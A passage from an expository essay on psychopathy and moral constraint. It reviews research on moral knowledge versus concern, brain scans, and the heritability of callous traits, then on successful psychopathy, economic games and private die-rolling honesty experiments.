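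The evidence on empathy is less favourable. Most of the tests that Larsen and his colleagues reviewed found no lack of empathy in people with psychopathic traits. Green's objection to those tests also helps to defend Blair's theory, which is about being bothered by distress, not recognising it. But the results make it harder to treat it as an established fact that psychopathic people lack a response to distress.

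The theory also explains violence better than theft. If a customer overpays and never finds out, a cashier who keeps the extra money sees no distress to learn from. Children presumably extend what they learn from crying siblings to victims they cannot see, but doing so requires more than the basic mechanism.

### Knowing without caring

Cima and colleagues tested the idea that psychopathic people understand morality. They gave 21 dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 men with no convictions, all in the Netherlands. The psychopathic group showed flat emotional responses. Their levels of the stress hormone cortisol did not rise significantly during a stressful task, while those of the other two groups did. Yet all three groups were more willing to cause harm at a distance, for example by flipping a switch, than with their own hands, and the groups' answers did not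 differ significantly.

The experiment supports only part of the paper's title, which has become a slogan. The researchers did not measure whether the men cared. They inferred indifference because the men gave ordinary answers but had committed serious crimes, and poor self-control could also explain that combination.

The study was also small. With groups of 14 and 35, researchers would miss a moderate difference of 0.4 standard deviations about three times in four. On eight of the 11 dilemmas in which hurting one person would benefit others, the psychopathic men were more willing to cause the harm. This pattern could easily be chance, but the results are not strong evidence that psychopathic men think like everyone else.

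The wording of the question also matters. Cima and colleagues asked "Would you X?", which is about what a person would do, and people may do things they believe are wrong. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* (2013), a study of 102 French students, measured choice and judgment separately. Students with more psychopathic traits differed in what they would choose to do but not in what they judged acceptable, as the concern explanation predicts. It is less clear why the Dutch offenders, who had far more serious histories, showed no difference when asked about their choices.

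Another way to separate knowledge from concern is to ask some people what they find acceptable and others what society finds acceptable. If psychopathic people are simply mistaken about society's standards, psychopathy should distort both sets of answers equally. If they know the standards but do not share them, it should distort only the answers about what they themselves find acceptable. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes such an experiment with American online workers, and the results suggested that both explanations were partly right. So the difference may lie partly in knowledge, although misjudging what other people think is a milder failing than having no idea that anything is wrong.

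### Missing the signs of punishment

The third explanation comes from experiments on passive avoidance, learning to hold back from an action that brings punishment. In a typical version, numbers appear on a screen one at a time. Pressing a button wins money for some numbers and loses it for others, and participants have to learn which are which by trial and error. Psychopathic offenders often keep pressing for the losing numbers. Lack of concern for others cannot explain this, since the money they lose is their own.

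An older theory is that psychopathic people are less afraid of punishment. The response modulation hypothesis, associated with the psychologist Joseph Newman, attributes their behaviour to a problem with attention. Smith and Lilienfeld (2015), in *The Response Modulation Hypothesis of Psychopathy*, describe it as difficulty in adjusting one's behaviour once a dominant response has taken hold. On this account, a person intent on winning does not stop to take in signs that they should change what they are doing. The two theories make different predictions when there is no reward to pursue. If psychopathic people are less afraid, they should still be careless about punishment, but if their problem is attention, they should avoid it about as well as anyone else.

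Arnett, Smith and Newman (1997), in *Approach and Avoidance Motivation in Psychopathic Criminal Offenders During Passive Avoidance*, tried to find out whether psychopathic offenders are too strongly driven toward rewards, have trouble holding back, or notice signals to stop too late. In their first study, participants worked for rewards until responding had become their dominant habit, and then also had to hold back at certain signals to avoid punishment. Heart rates and response speeds among low-anxiety psychopathic offenders best fitted two of these explanations, a strong drive toward rewards and late noticing of signals, and only the second concerns attention.

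The effects are modest here too. Smith and Lilienfeld found an average correlation of 0.20 between psychopathy and response modulation deficits. *Psychopathy and response inhibition* combined 17 studies in which a total of 1,394 participants had to withhold a response at a signal, and found that people higher in psychopathy performed worse (r = −0.143). *Executive functions in psychopathy*, which covers 50 studies and 5,694 people, reports small deficits in inhibition and planning that were associated with the impulsive and antisocial traits but not the callous ones.

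That pattern suggests that poor self-control and lack of concern are separate problems, though some people have both. Poor self-control is a plausible explanation for grabbing a note from the till, but an unlikely one for a carefully planned fraud that lasts ten years.

### The dispute over brain scans

Brain scans might help resolve these ambiguous answers. If the amygdala, a small region that helps people learn from fear and distress, worked poorly in psychopathic people, Blair's theory would have a physical basis. Some writers treat this as largely settled. Sonne and Gash (2018), in *Psychopathy to Altruism*, describe emotional processing as "profoundly muted" in psychopaths. Lasko, Chester and colleagues (2019), in *An investigation of the relationship between psychopathy and greater gray matter density*, cite studies of male prisoners in which those with more psychopathic traits had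 less grey matter in the amygdala and other regions involved in emotion. In one of these studies, these differences accounted for about 20% of the variation in psychopathy scores.

Jarkko Jalava, Stephanie Griffiths, Larsen and colleagues dispute this picture. In *Is the Psychopathic Brain an Artifact of Coding Bias?* (2021), they compared original studies of brain structure with the reviews that cite them, and found that null results made up a much smaller share of the findings in the reviews than in the studies. This can happen without dishonesty, because a scanning study compares many regions and a reviewer looking for abnormalities will naturally write down the few that differed.

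For their own experiments, Lasko and colleagues predicted that psychopathic people who stay out of trouble would have more grey matter in a part of the prefrontal cortex that helps with self-control. Among 80 people in long-term relationships, the link was not statistically significant, and the psychopathy questionnaire was not very reliable. Among 64 students, the link was significant on the left side of the brain, for callous but not for impulsive traits. Lasko and colleagues report the first result openly in the text and call their findings preliminary. But the abstract describes a positive association across the two studies, so someone who reads only the abstract will probably think that both studies found a significant link.

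Defenders of brain imaging can argue that there may be real differences to find despite the inconsistent results. Lasko and colleagues point out that many studies combine callous, unanxious people with impulsive, anxious ones, and that most rely on prisoners. If the two groups have different brains, studies that mix them in different proportions will produce different results. This is a reasonable defence of further research, but it also implies that the existing scans do not support confident statements about "the psychopathic brain".

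Even a reliable brain difference might not show what psychopathic people lack. Cima and colleagues mention an imaging study in which people with high psychopathy scores had less amygdala activity than others while considering moral dilemmas but gave the same answers.

### What the evidence favours

The evidence is weakest for the claim that psychopathic people do not know right from wrong. Blair's result came from ten psychopathic men, the larger study with a better method did not reproduce it, and the meta-analysis found only a slight difference. Gaps in moral knowledge may still be part of the explanation, especially if knowing that something is wrong includes understanding why.

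Lack of moral concern explains the evidence best, though the case for it rests partly on ruling out the other explanations. It accounts for people who can recite moral rules but still break them in planned ways, and it is consistent with the findings on harm and fear. But researchers have mostly inferred indifference from behaviour instead of measuring it. Poor self-control has more direct support, but mainly as an explanation of the impulsive traits.

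None of these differences is large enough to identify a person as psychopathic. With a correlation of 0.14, a person two standard deviations above the average in psychopathy would have about a 39% chance of giving moral answers that are more ordinary than the typical person's. The same person would have about a 34% chance of doing better than the typical person at response modulation.

The true difference in concern could be larger than these figures suggest. All the studies of moral judgement that Marshall and colleagues combined used hypothetical cases, in which people give up nothing by choosing the right answer. These studies could not have detected a lack of concern that appears when doing the right thing requires a sacrifice, which is when it should show most clearly.

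## Why do people with similar upbringings acquire different constraints?

Two sisters grow up in the same house, with the same parents and the same rules about other people's money. Years later, both work as cashiers. When a customer overpays by thirty euros, one sister calls the customer back and the other keeps the money. The sisters inherited different genes, and their childhoods were probably less alike than they looked from outside, so researchers can't tell from an ordinary family which of these made the difference. They have learned more from families with twins or adopted children.

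Most of this research measures callous-unemotional traits, meaning low guilt, low empathy and shallow feeling in a child. Psychologists study them as a possible precursor of psychopathy.

### What twins can show

Identical twins share all their DNA, while fraternal twins share half on average, like other siblings. Both kinds usually grow up in the same home at the same time. If identical twins are more alike in callousness than fraternal twins, genes are the likely reason.

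Suppose the scores of identical twins correlate at 0.70 and those of fraternal twins at 0.40. A simple formula named after the geneticist Douglas Falconer, which Lineback, Baer and colleagues, in *Independent Contributions of Callous-Unemotional Behaviors and Quantitative Autistic Traits to Aggression*, applied to preschool twins, turns these correlations into percentages:

heritability = 2 × (identical correlation − fraternal correlation)

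The correlation of 0.70 between identical twins reflects the whole effect of genes plus the effect of shared surroundings, while the correlation of 0.40 between fraternal twins reflects half the effect of genes plus the same shared surroundings. The gap of 0.30 is therefore half the effect of genes, and doubling it gives 0.60, or 60% of the variation. Subtracting 0.60 from 0.70 leaves 0.10, or 10%, for shared surroundings. The remaining 30% is the amount by which identical twins fall short of a perfect correlation, and it covers everything that makes them differ, including measurement error.

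The formula assumes that people do not treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins in ways that affect callousness. If parents do, the formula overestimates the influence of genes.

### What heritability does not mean

The 60%, called heritability, is the share of the differences in callousness within one population at one time that is due to genetic differences. It does not mean that 60% of a particular girl's callousness comes from her genes, because her genes and environment produce it together. If every family raised its children equally well, heritability would rise, because upbringing would no longer make children differ.

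A heritable trait can still change. If a new school programme made every child less callous by the same amount, the twin correlations and the heritability would stay the same. Individuals also change. *Preempting the Development of Antisocial Behavior and Psychopathic Traits* (2021) cites a study by Lynam and others in which psychopathy scores at age 13 accounted for only 10% of the variation at age 24.

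Parents can matter a lot even when twin studies give a low estimate for the effect of shared environment. Suppose warm parenting greatly helps children with certain genes but barely helps others. Identical twins would respond to it in the same way and fraternal twins often would not, so the effect would be included in the genetic estimate even though it depends on what the parents do.

### How heritable is callousness?

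Essi Viding and colleagues reported the first twin study of high psychopathic tendencies in young children in *Evidence for substantial genetic risk for psychopathy in 7-year-olds* (2005). Teachers rated 3,687 pairs of British twins, and the researchers selected children who scored at least 1.3 standard deviations above the average in callousness. They looked at how much closer to the average the other twin scored. If the difference is smaller for identical twins than for fraternal ones, genes help to explain why some children are extreme. *Psychopathic personality traits in 5 year old twins* gives the study's heritability estimate as 67%, with an interval of 47% to 87%. For antisocial behaviour, heritability was 81% among children who were also very callous and 30% among those who were not. Children who behave equally badly may therefore do so for different reasons.

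With real correlations, Falconer's formula gives results close to the invented example. Takahashi, Pease and colleagues (2020), in *Genetic and environmental influences on the developmental trajectory of callous‐unemotional traits*, used mothers' ratings of 8,958 twin pairs from the same British project. At age 7 the correlations were 0.65 for identical twins and 0.35 for fraternal twins, so the formula attributes 60% of the variation to genes, 5% to shared surroundings and 35% to everything else. At 16 the correlations were 0.82 and 0.54, which gives 56%, 26% and 18%. Because one mother rates both twins, a mother who thinks well of all children will rate her twins alike, and the formula will count that similarity as an effect of shared surroundings.

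*The genetic underpinnings of callous-unemotional traits* (Blair, Roberson-Nay and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 24 studies with usable figures and put the heritability of these traits at 36% to 67%. However, Lineback and colleagues studied 113 preschool pairs and found that lack of caring and lack of emotion were heritable but callous behaviour in the narrow sense was not, although a sample this small can easily miss a genetic effect.

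Estimates for adults are similar or somewhat lower. *Callous–unemotional traits as a cross-disorders construct* lists a study of 1,252 twins in which genes accounted for 48% of the variation at age 17 and 42% at 24. Experiences and accidents that the twins did not share accounted for the rest. For psychopathic personality as a whole, *Psychopathic personality traits in 5 year old twins* describes adult heritability as moderate to high and the effect of shared surroundings as small or absent.

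Nobody has found the genes responsible. According to Blair and colleagues, early studies of single genes have not replicated well, and two genome-wide searches found no location that passed the usual statistical test. This could be because many genes each have a tiny effect, or because twin studies overestimate the genetic share.

### Adopted children

Adopted children inherit their genes from one set of parents and are raised by another. The Early Growth and Development Study followed 561 adopted children, half of whom had joined their adoptive families within two days of birth. Their biological mothers answered questions about whether they had ever committed serious antisocial acts. When the children were 18 months old, researchers filmed some of the adoptive mothers during a three-minute tidy-up and counted remarks such as "good job". At 27 months, the adoptive mothers rated how callous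 the children were.

Adopted children were more callous if their biological mothers were more antisocial, though the effect was small. Children whose biological mothers were one standard deviation above average in serious antisocial behaviour were about 0.16 standard deviations above average in callousness. The figure was 0.24 when the adoptive mother gave little praise and 0.01 when she gave a lot, so the inherited risk practically disappeared with frequent praise.

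This is good evidence that genes and upbringing work together, but three minutes of praise is a limited measure of warmth. A mother who praises her child readily may also rate the child more favorably on a questionnaire. The adoptive families were better off than most, and findings in 27-month-old toddlers are weak evidence about adult psychopathy.

A companion paper, *Heritable temperament pathways to early callous-unemotional behaviour* (2016), suggests that the children inherit fearlessness. Fearless biological mothers tended to have fearless toddlers, who then became more callous, and warm adoptive parenting weakened this link as well. A fearless child may learn less from a telling-off because they shrug it off, much as the boy in Blair's account shrugs off his sister's crying.

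That would also explain why the kind of parenting matters. *The Influence of Parenting on Callous-Unemotional Traits*, an editorial on a study of 9,260 twin pairs, notes that harsh parenting was only modestly associated with callousness. It argues that warmth probably matters more for these children than discipline. But children also affect their parents. In one study it describes, callous traits in arrested teenage boys predicted a later loss of parental warmth, but warmth did not predict a later fall in callousness.

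### Can parent training help?

If warmth protects callous children, teaching parents to be warmer should help those children. *Parent Training Adapted to the Needs of Children With Callous–Unemotional Traits* (Fleming, Neo and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 43 families whose children, aged 3 to 7, had serious behaviour problems and high callousness scores. A therapist behind a one-way mirror coached each parent through a headset. In the standard programme, parents practised praise and play, and then using time-out consistently. The adapted version also coached parents to show affection, rewarded good behaviour with tokens and taught the children to notice and respond to distress.

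By the end of treatment, conduct and callousness had improved in both groups, and the groups did not differ. Over the next three months, the standard group lost some of its improvement in conduct and fell 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations behind the adapted group. Parents often seek help when a child is at their worst, so some of these children might have improved without treatment. The trial cannot show how many, because every family received some treatment.

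Other trials followed families for longer. *Possible Interventions for Preventing the Development of Psychopathic Traits among Children* describes one with 66 families in which psychopathy scores fell by 0.95 standard deviations after parent training at home and were still 0.89 below where they started after 20 months. In another, with children aged 3 to 5, callousness fell by 0.85 and the change lasted a year. These figures measure change from the treated children's own earlier scores, which normally makes the effect look larger than a comparison with untreated children would.

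The wider evidence is less encouraging. A meta-analysis of 60 treatment studies with 9,405 participants found that callousness fell by an average of only 0.09 standard deviations, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. It fell by 0.21 in treatments that worked on parenting. Callous children's behaviour improved much more, by about one standard deviation. That was as much as other children's improved, but callous children had behaved worse at the start and still did after treatment.

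Treatment results for teenagers are small and inconsistent. In one trial covered by *Identification of treatment elements for adolescents with callous unemotional traits*, teenagers rated themselves 0.27 standard deviations less callous after 78 weeks, while their caregivers reported a change of 0.07, which could easily be due to chance. Adults seem to be able to improve a callous child's behavior more reliably than they can teach the child to care about others.

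### Why identical twins differ

Genes and a shared home cannot explain why one identical twin is more callous than the other. Some of the difference must come from experiences that only one of them had, such as a cruel teacher, a head injury or a loyal friend. Parents may also treat identical twins differently. Waller, Hyde and colleagues (2018) compared identical twins in *Parenting is an Environmental Predictor of Callous-Unemotional Traits and Aggression* and concluded that parenting has an effect independent of genes. However, an earlier study with the same design found little evidence that harsh parenting has such an effect.

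Unshared experience seems to matter more for some children than for others. Tomlinson and Pezzoli, in *Understanding the nature and nurture of callous-unemotional traits*, describe two twin samples, one American and one British, in which unshared experience had more influence on callousness among more anxious children. One explanation is that some anxious children become callous in response to trauma or hardship, while callous children with little anxiety owe their callousness more to their genes. But the researchers did not measure trauma, so this explanation remains a guess.

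Chance in development is another possible cause. Genes do not specify every connection in a brain, and small accidents of growth can make two genetically identical brains slightly different before either child has been taught anything. Twin studies cannot measure the effects of these accidents directly, because they fall into the same leftover category as the effects of unshared experience.

Measurement error also falls into that category, and it may be large. In the study by Takahashi and colleagues, the mothers' ratings at age 7 had a reliability of 0.75, so about a quarter of the variation in scores may have been noise. The leftover share at that age was 35%, so noise could account for most of it. However, when the researchers combined ratings from four ages, which removes errors that affect only one age, 21.7% of the variation in the children's underlying starting level was still unshared.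 Identical twins therefore probably differ in lasting ways, unless their mothers decided early on that one twin was more difficult and kept rating them accordingly.

Unshared influences also help explain differences in how children's callousness changes over time. The same analysis attributed 43.6% of the variation in how it rose or fell to genes, mostly different ones from those behind the starting level, and 43.2% to unshared influences. Hung, Ganiban and Saudino (2025) studied 310 pairs of preschool twins in *Genetic and Environmental Influences on the Development of Callous-Unemotional Behaviors* and found that unshared influences were the main reason some children's callousness changed more than others'.

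### Why the variation persists

If genes for callousness harmed the people who carry them, we might expect natural selection to have removed them. One theory is that selection favours callousness while it is rare, because a few exploiters do well among many trusting people but badly once they mostly meet each other. Another is that mildly harmful mutations keep arising about as fast as selection removes them. The direct evidence for either theory is weak. *Meta-analysis suggests psychopathy may be an adaptation, rather than a mental disorder* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2022) reports an indirect test of the first. If psychopathy came from disturbed brain development, psychopathic people should be left-handed or ambidextrous more often than other people. Across 16 studies with 1,818 participants, they generally were not. But so few studies could easily miss a difference, and even if there is none, that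 would not show that psychopathy ever helped anyone have more children. Researchers have not found any single important gene, which fits the mutation theory but also fits many others.

### The learner, the lessons and chance

People can acquire different moral constraints because they learn differently, because they get different lessons, or by chance. A fearless toddler learns differently from a timid one, and a child whose parents praise kindness gets different lessons from one whose parents mostly shout. Even two children with the same genes and very similar lessons may develop different constraints because of accidents that nobody noticed.

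The percentages from twin studies do not exactly match these three sources. The genetic share mostly reflects differences between learners, but it also includes lessons prompted by children's own behaviour, as when a callous boy's parents gradually become colder towards him. The unshared part mixes lessons, chance and measurement error. To isolate chance, researchers would have to raise the same child many times in exactly the same way and measure how much the resulting adults differed. Identical twins are the closest they can get, but each pair provides only two attempts, and the twins' lessons are never quite the same.

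## Can people with little empathy or guilt behave well?

A cashier who has never felt guilty may still return every overpayment, perhaps because she wants to keep her job or thinks stealing is beneath her. Psychologists call people with psychopathic traits who stay out of trouble "successful" or "subclinical" psychopaths. Such people clearly exist, but their good behaviour seems to depend heavily on restraints other than empathy or guilt.

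Researchers often use "subclinical psychopathy" and "successful psychopathy" interchangeably, but the terms mean different things. Subclinical psychopathy means having psychopathic traits that are stronger than average but below the cut-off for psychopathy. Successful psychopathy means having strong psychopathic traits along with some kind of good outcome. On Hare's checklist, a petty thief who scores 20 is subclinical but not successful, while a respected surgeon who scores 32 is successful but not subclinical.

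### What counts as success?

A lack of criminal convictions is the easiest standard to apply, but it misses many crimes. *Adults with more severe psychopathy in the community show increased social discounting* compared highly psychopathic members of the public with a control group. Their odds of having a conviction were 3.1 times those of the controls, but their odds of reporting that they had committed a crime were 13 times as high. (The odds are the chance that something happened divided by the chance that it did not.) For example, if 30% of the controls had committed a crime and 5% had a conviction, the figures for the psychopathic group would be about 85% and 14%, so most of that group would have broken the law without being convicted. Some of the gap may arise because psychopathic people are less embarrassed to admit to crimes.

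A good career is a different standard. *Selfish risk-seeking can provide an evolutionary advantage in a conditional public goods game* (Testori, Eisenbarth and Hoyle, 2022) cites evidence that fearless, dominant people do better professionally. But a manager who takes credit for other people's work and bullies anyone who objects may have an excellent career. Useful conduct, such as helping strangers in danger, is a much stricter standard and the closest to what most people mean by behaving well.

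Some researchers have used very loose criteria for calling a psychopath "successful". For their brain scans, Lasko and colleagues counted participants as successful if they had been in an exclusive relationship for at least six months or were at university. Findings about "successful psychopaths" may therefore describe groups with little in common.

### Three models

The simplest explanation of successful psychopathy is that the traits are milder. In a compensatory model, the traits are equally severe, but strengths such as self-control restrain them. A third possibility is a different mix of traits, such as a lot of boldness and callousness but little impulsiveness.

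If successful psychopathic people have milder traits, they should score lower than other psychopathic people on all of them. If they are compensating, they should score as high as the others but also be unusually strong in something else. If they have a different mix of traits, they should score high on some and low on others.

The compensatory and different-mix models are hard to tell apart in a single survey, because good self-control might be a separate strength or just the absence of one psychopathic trait, disinhibition. Researchers can learn more by following people over time to see whether a boy with good self-control started out impulsive and learned to restrain himself, which is compensation, or was never impulsive, which is a different mix.

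The different-mix model can also be true by definition. *A French translation and validation of the Durand Adaptive Psychopathic Traits Questionnaire* (Durand, 2018) reports that researchers initially defined successful psychopaths as people who combine core psychopathic traits with charm and resilience to stress. Anyone who fits that definition will have an unusual mix of traits.

### Young offenders who gained self-control

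Lasko and Chester (2021), in *What makes a "successful" psychopath?*, tested the compensatory model with data on 1,354 adolescents whom courts had found responsible for offences. Over seven years, those with higher psychopathy scores at the start gained self-control, including control over their aggression, faster than the others. As the model predicts, this difference was greater among those who reoffended less.

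However, part of the faster gain may be catching up. Psychopathy scores partly reflect impulsiveness, so adolescents with high scores probably had more room to improve. Lasko and Chester write, in a passage quoted in PsyPost's *Longitudinal study suggests greater impulse control separates successful from unsuccessful psychopaths* (2021), that the successful group may develop self-control faster than more prosocial peers but still end up with less of it. Catching up does not explain why those who reoffended less gained more self-control, but a steady job or a move away from old friends could have both improved an offender's self-control and reduced his offending.

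Success in this study meant only committing fewer further offences. The science writer Emma Young quotes the researchers as saying that the findings probably apply to other forms of success. That seems optimistic, because the reasons one teenager commits two more burglaries instead of ten may not explain why a callous surgeon stays honest.

Other research supports the idea that impulse control matters. *From Stable Traits to Dynamic Mechanisms* describes a meta-analysis in which juvenile delinquency was more strongly related to impulsiveness than to callousness. However, *Dark Triad Psychopathy Outperforms Self-Control in Predicting Antisocial Outcomes* presents psychopathy as a better predictor than self-control. These results are compatible because measures of psychopathy usually include impulsiveness, but the second is a reason to doubt that self-control can fully make up for the other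 psychopathic traits.

### Callous adolescents with few conduct problems

*Stability Subtypes of Callous–Unemotional Traits and Conduct Disorder Symptoms and Their Correlates* (Eisenbarth, Demetriou and colleagues, 2016) surveyed 2,038 adolescents in Cyprus twice, a year apart. Of the 294 who were highly callous both times, 180 (61%) reported few conduct problems such as stealing, bullying and vandalism.

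Milder callousness does not explain why these 180 behaved better. On a callousness scale from 0 to 72, they averaged 34 in the first survey, and the 114 callous adolescents with conduct problems averaged 36. This difference was not statistically significant. (It was slightly larger and significant a year later.) The largest group, with few problems of any kind, averaged 20.

The well-behaved callous group differed more in other ways. They scored 5.2 out of 10 for impulsiveness, against 7.8 for the callous group with conduct problems, and they were also less narcissistic, less keen on thrills and under less pressure from their friends. Since they were already less impulsive in the first survey, the different-mix model fits them better than the compensatory one, though they may have learned self-control earlier in childhood. The milder-traits model also fits if psychopathy means the whole set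 of traits and not just callousness, because these adolescents had less of it overall.

They still reported some planned aggression. On a 24-point scale that covers things like fighting to show who is on top, they averaged 3.0, far below the 9.6 of the callous group with conduct problems but nearly twice the 1.6 of the largest group. All these figures come from the adolescents themselves, so a callous teenager who lied about stealing would have been counted among the well-behaved.

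### Fearlessness and heroism

The American psychologist David Lykken thought that fearlessness could lead to either crime or heroism. He called heroes and psychopaths "twigs in the same genetic branch". He argued that where scolding fails, warm parents could give a fearless child a healthy pride, and the child would then behave well to keep thinking of himself as a good person.

In *Psychopathy and Pride*, Costello, Unterberger and colleagues (2018) tested this with 339 American online workers. They measured fearless dominance, which is close to boldness, and asked how often people had performed everyday heroic acts, such as trying to break up a fight. Fearless dominance correlated at 0.31 with heroic acts and at 0.26 with antisocial behaviour. If all three followed bell curves, 60% of people with above-average fearless dominance would be above average in heroic acts, and 58% in antisocial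 behaviour.

So fearless people reported more of both, as Lykken expected, but there are more mundane explanations. Bold people may boast more, and someone who breaks up fights has to spend time where fights happen.

Lykken's account of what turns a fearless child into a hero received less support. Neither pride nor positive parenting significantly weakened the link between fearless dominance and antisocial behaviour, and neither strengthened the link with heroism. Two measures of healthy self-regard strengthened the link with inspiring leadership, but the effect was small and participants rated their own leadership.

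Critics object that fearlessness is at most a side feature of psychopathy, as in the dispute over boldness. If they are right, studying brave people who score high on fearless dominance teaches us little about people without guilt. Costello and colleagues' data partly support the objection. Scores on their guilt scale, which included a question about keeping excess change that a shop assistant has not noticed, correlated at −0.56 with coldheartedness but only −0.24 with fearless dominance. Coldheartedness was not significantly related to heroic acts.

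But guilt itself was also almost unrelated to how many heroic acts people reported. Guilt mainly keeps people from doing things, so perhaps we should not expect it to make someone step into a fight.

### Reasons other than guilt

Fear of punishment can restrain someone who feels no guilt, though it should work less well on people who are not easily frightened. Reputation can restrain people from acts that nobody would punish, as long as others might hear about them. Long-term self-interest discourages still more acts, because an honest employee can expect years of salary and perhaps a promotion. Acting on it requires patience, however, so it should do little to restrain impulsive people.

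Pride and explicit principle can work even when nobody is watching. A man may refuse to steal from a till because he considers petty theft beneath him, though he may feel differently about a large fraud. Kant imagined a man who is cold by temperament and indifferent to other people's suffering, but who helps them because he thinks it is his duty. If such a man reliably keeps to his principles when breaking them would benefit him, he has an acquired moral constraint even though he feels no guilt. It is hard to know how many people are like this, since anyone can claim to live by principles.

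### Games with and without punishment

Economic games can show how much of a person's good conduct depends on the threat of punishment. Manfred Spitzer and colleagues (2007) had people divide money between themselves and another player. In some rounds the other player had to accept the division, and in others they could pay to punish an unfair one. People who scored high on Machiavellianism shared little when they could not be punished but followed the fairness norm when they could. The same people played under both conditions, so the change cannot be explained by a difference in character between two groups.

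*Psychopathy and Economic Behavior Among Prison Inmates* (Balafoutas, García-Gallego and colleagues, 2021) reports on four games played by 176 men in two Greek prisons. The researchers guaranteed anonymity, and no guards were present. In a trust game, one prisoner could choose €10 each for himself and a second prisoner, or trust the second prisoner with €40. The second prisoner could then split the money equally or keep €35. Keeping €35 carried no penalty within the game, but about two-thirds of the second prisoners split the money equally. They averaged 55 on a psychopathy questionnaire scored from 26 to 104, while those who kept the €35 averaged 65.

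The same prisoners also played a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player earns more by defecting (acting selfishly) whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate. Here 55% cooperated, and they averaged 55 on the questionnaire, compared with 62 for those who defected. In a corruption game played by other prisoners, 23 acted as officials choosing between two firms' bids for a public project. The officials who took the higher bribe averaged 40, and those who chose the better project averaged 26. (The second figure is really 25.75, below the lowest total the questionnaire allows as described, so the researchers probably scored these sessions differently. That would not affect the comparison.)

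Psychopathy scores were unrelated to some of the prisoners' choices. Prisoners who trusted the other player scored about the same as those who did not, and those playing firms scored about the same whether they offered large or small bribes. The groups were small, and Balafoutas and colleagues suspected that some prisoners doubted that the experimenters were independent of the prison authorities. Some of the more psychopathic men may therefore have behaved well to make a good impression, which would make the differences look smaller than they are.

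The results differ when players can retaliate. In *Propensity to Punish in High Psychopathy may Promote Cooperation*, Balbuena, Kolla and Logan (2026) gave a psychopathy questionnaire to 448 male students and recruited 31 from the top quarter of scorers and 29 from the bottom quarter. Each then played 40 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with the same partner. If both cooperated, they got 2.5 points each, and if both defected, they got 1 each. If only one defected, he got 5 and the other got nothing.

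High scorers defected without provocation 42% of the time and low scorers 45%, a difference that could easily be chance. After a partner defected, however, high scorers retaliated 78% of the time and low scorers 68%. The test for that difference apparently treated every round as independent, although each man made 40 linked decisions, so the result is less certain than it looks.

Balbuena and colleagues suggest that psychopathic people may promote cooperation by punishing those who defect. Players did defect less in pairs that combined a high and a low scorer. But players were generally more likely to defect after their partner had done so, which suggests that punishment often led to more punishment. Pairs of two high scorers earned about one point less per player per round, after statistical adjustment. Each point was worth only one cent, so players had little reason to defect. Overall,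 high and low scorers each won about 74 points.

The researchers also used the students' habits in a computer simulation, in which strategies that earned more became more common. They added "tit-for-tat", a strategy that starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move. It drove out both the high and the low scorers on psychopathy in all 50 runs. The high scorers won every run when the researchers made tit-for-tat less consistent, so that it defected without provocation 15% of the time and let 15% of defections go unpunished.

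The prisoners made anonymous choices with no further rounds, and the more psychopathic ones took more for themselves. The students had to face the same partner again, and the more psychopathic ones were no more likely to defect first. This fits the idea that more psychopathic people behave well when behaving badly has consequences for them. But prisoners and students differ in many other ways, and not every repeated game gives the same result. In one that Balbuena and colleagues describe, 24 psychopathic patients played against a computer programmed not to retaliate after a single defection, and they defected more often than men from the general population. They may have been exploiting this leniency or just have been more selfish.

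### Two employees with spotless records

Suppose Marta and Jonas have each approved invoices for the same company for ten years without stealing. Marta would feel terrible if she stole. Jonas would feel nothing, but he knows that auditors check one invoice in five.

Jonas could add a false invoice for €2,000. If the auditors caught him, he would lose his job and his reputation, which he values at €60,000. With a 20% chance of getting caught, his expected loss is €12,000, so he stays honest. He would start stealing if the chance fell below about 3.3%, where the expected loss equals the €2,000 gain. An observer could not tell from his record how close he is to that point.

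Several changes could make Jonas steal while Marta stays honest:

- The company cuts back its audits, or Jonas finds out which invoices the auditors will check.
- He plans to move abroad next month and no longer cares about his job or reputation.
- He sees a chance to steal more than €12,000 at the same risk.
- He gets control of the records that the auditors use.
- He finds a way to make a colleague take the blame.

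Marta might also give in to a large enough sum, but none of these changes removes her reason for being honest.

Other changes would make Marta the less reliable of the two. If a colleague with a sick child begs her to approve a false expense claim, the empathy that normally keeps her honest may lead her to agree. Jonas will refuse as long as the auditors might notice. Marta may also feel little guilt about overcharging thousands of customers by one cent each, because she cannot picture it hurting anyone. If the company cheats her out of a bonus, she may feel entitled to take the money back. If she makes an expensive mistake, she may be so ashamed that she hides it, whereas Jonas would report it if he expected the auditors to find it anyway.

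The company could try to find out what restrains each of them by sending an overpayment that the auditors seem unable to detect. If Jonas keeps it, the company learns something about what restrains him, but he might return it only because he suspects a test.

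## How much do ordinary people differ in following rules, and how much depends on the situation?

A secret test of honesty fails if the person being tested suspects that someone is watching. Economists avoid this problem with an experiment in which nobody, including the experimenter, can tell whether a particular person has lied. They can still estimate how many people in a group lied by comparing the group's results with those expected if everyone told the truth. Ordinary people differ widely in how honest they are, and many behave differently when the temptation, the people around them or the chance of exposure changes.

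### Rolling a die in private

Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi (2008), in *Lies in Disguise*, asked students in Zurich to roll a die and type in the first number they got. A one paid one Swiss franc (about $0.80), a two paid two francs, and so on up to five francs for a five, but a six paid nothing. The experimenters stayed out of the room and encouraged the students to keep rolling to check that the die was fair, so nobody could verify a student's report from the number left showing on the die.

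If all 389 first-time participants had been honest, about 65 (16.7%) would have reported a five. Instead, 136 (35.0%) did. Chance can't plausibly explain such a large gap, so at least about 71 people (18.3%) claimed a five they had not rolled.

Students who rolled a five had nothing to lie about, so all the false claims came from the 83.3% who rolled something else. Dividing 18.3 by 83.3 gives 22%, so at least 22% of the students who could gain by falsely claiming a five did so. That figure is also the upper limit on the share who would claim a five whatever they rolled, since some of the liars might have been honest after rolling, say, a four.

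Hardly anyone would lie to report a six, which paid nothing, so the 6.4% of students who reported one were presumably telling the truth. Only about one in six honest students would have rolled a six, so Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi multiplied this share by six and estimated that up to 39% of the students would have been honest whatever they rolled.

That leaves about 39% who were neither completely honest nor trying to earn as much as possible. Many of them seem to have rolled a low number and claimed a four, which 27.2% of the students reported. A four pays almost as much as a five and looks less suspicious. Some students may also have disliked looking greedy. When 34 others could choose any payment from zero to five francs without rolling a die, 29 took five francs, four took four and one took one.

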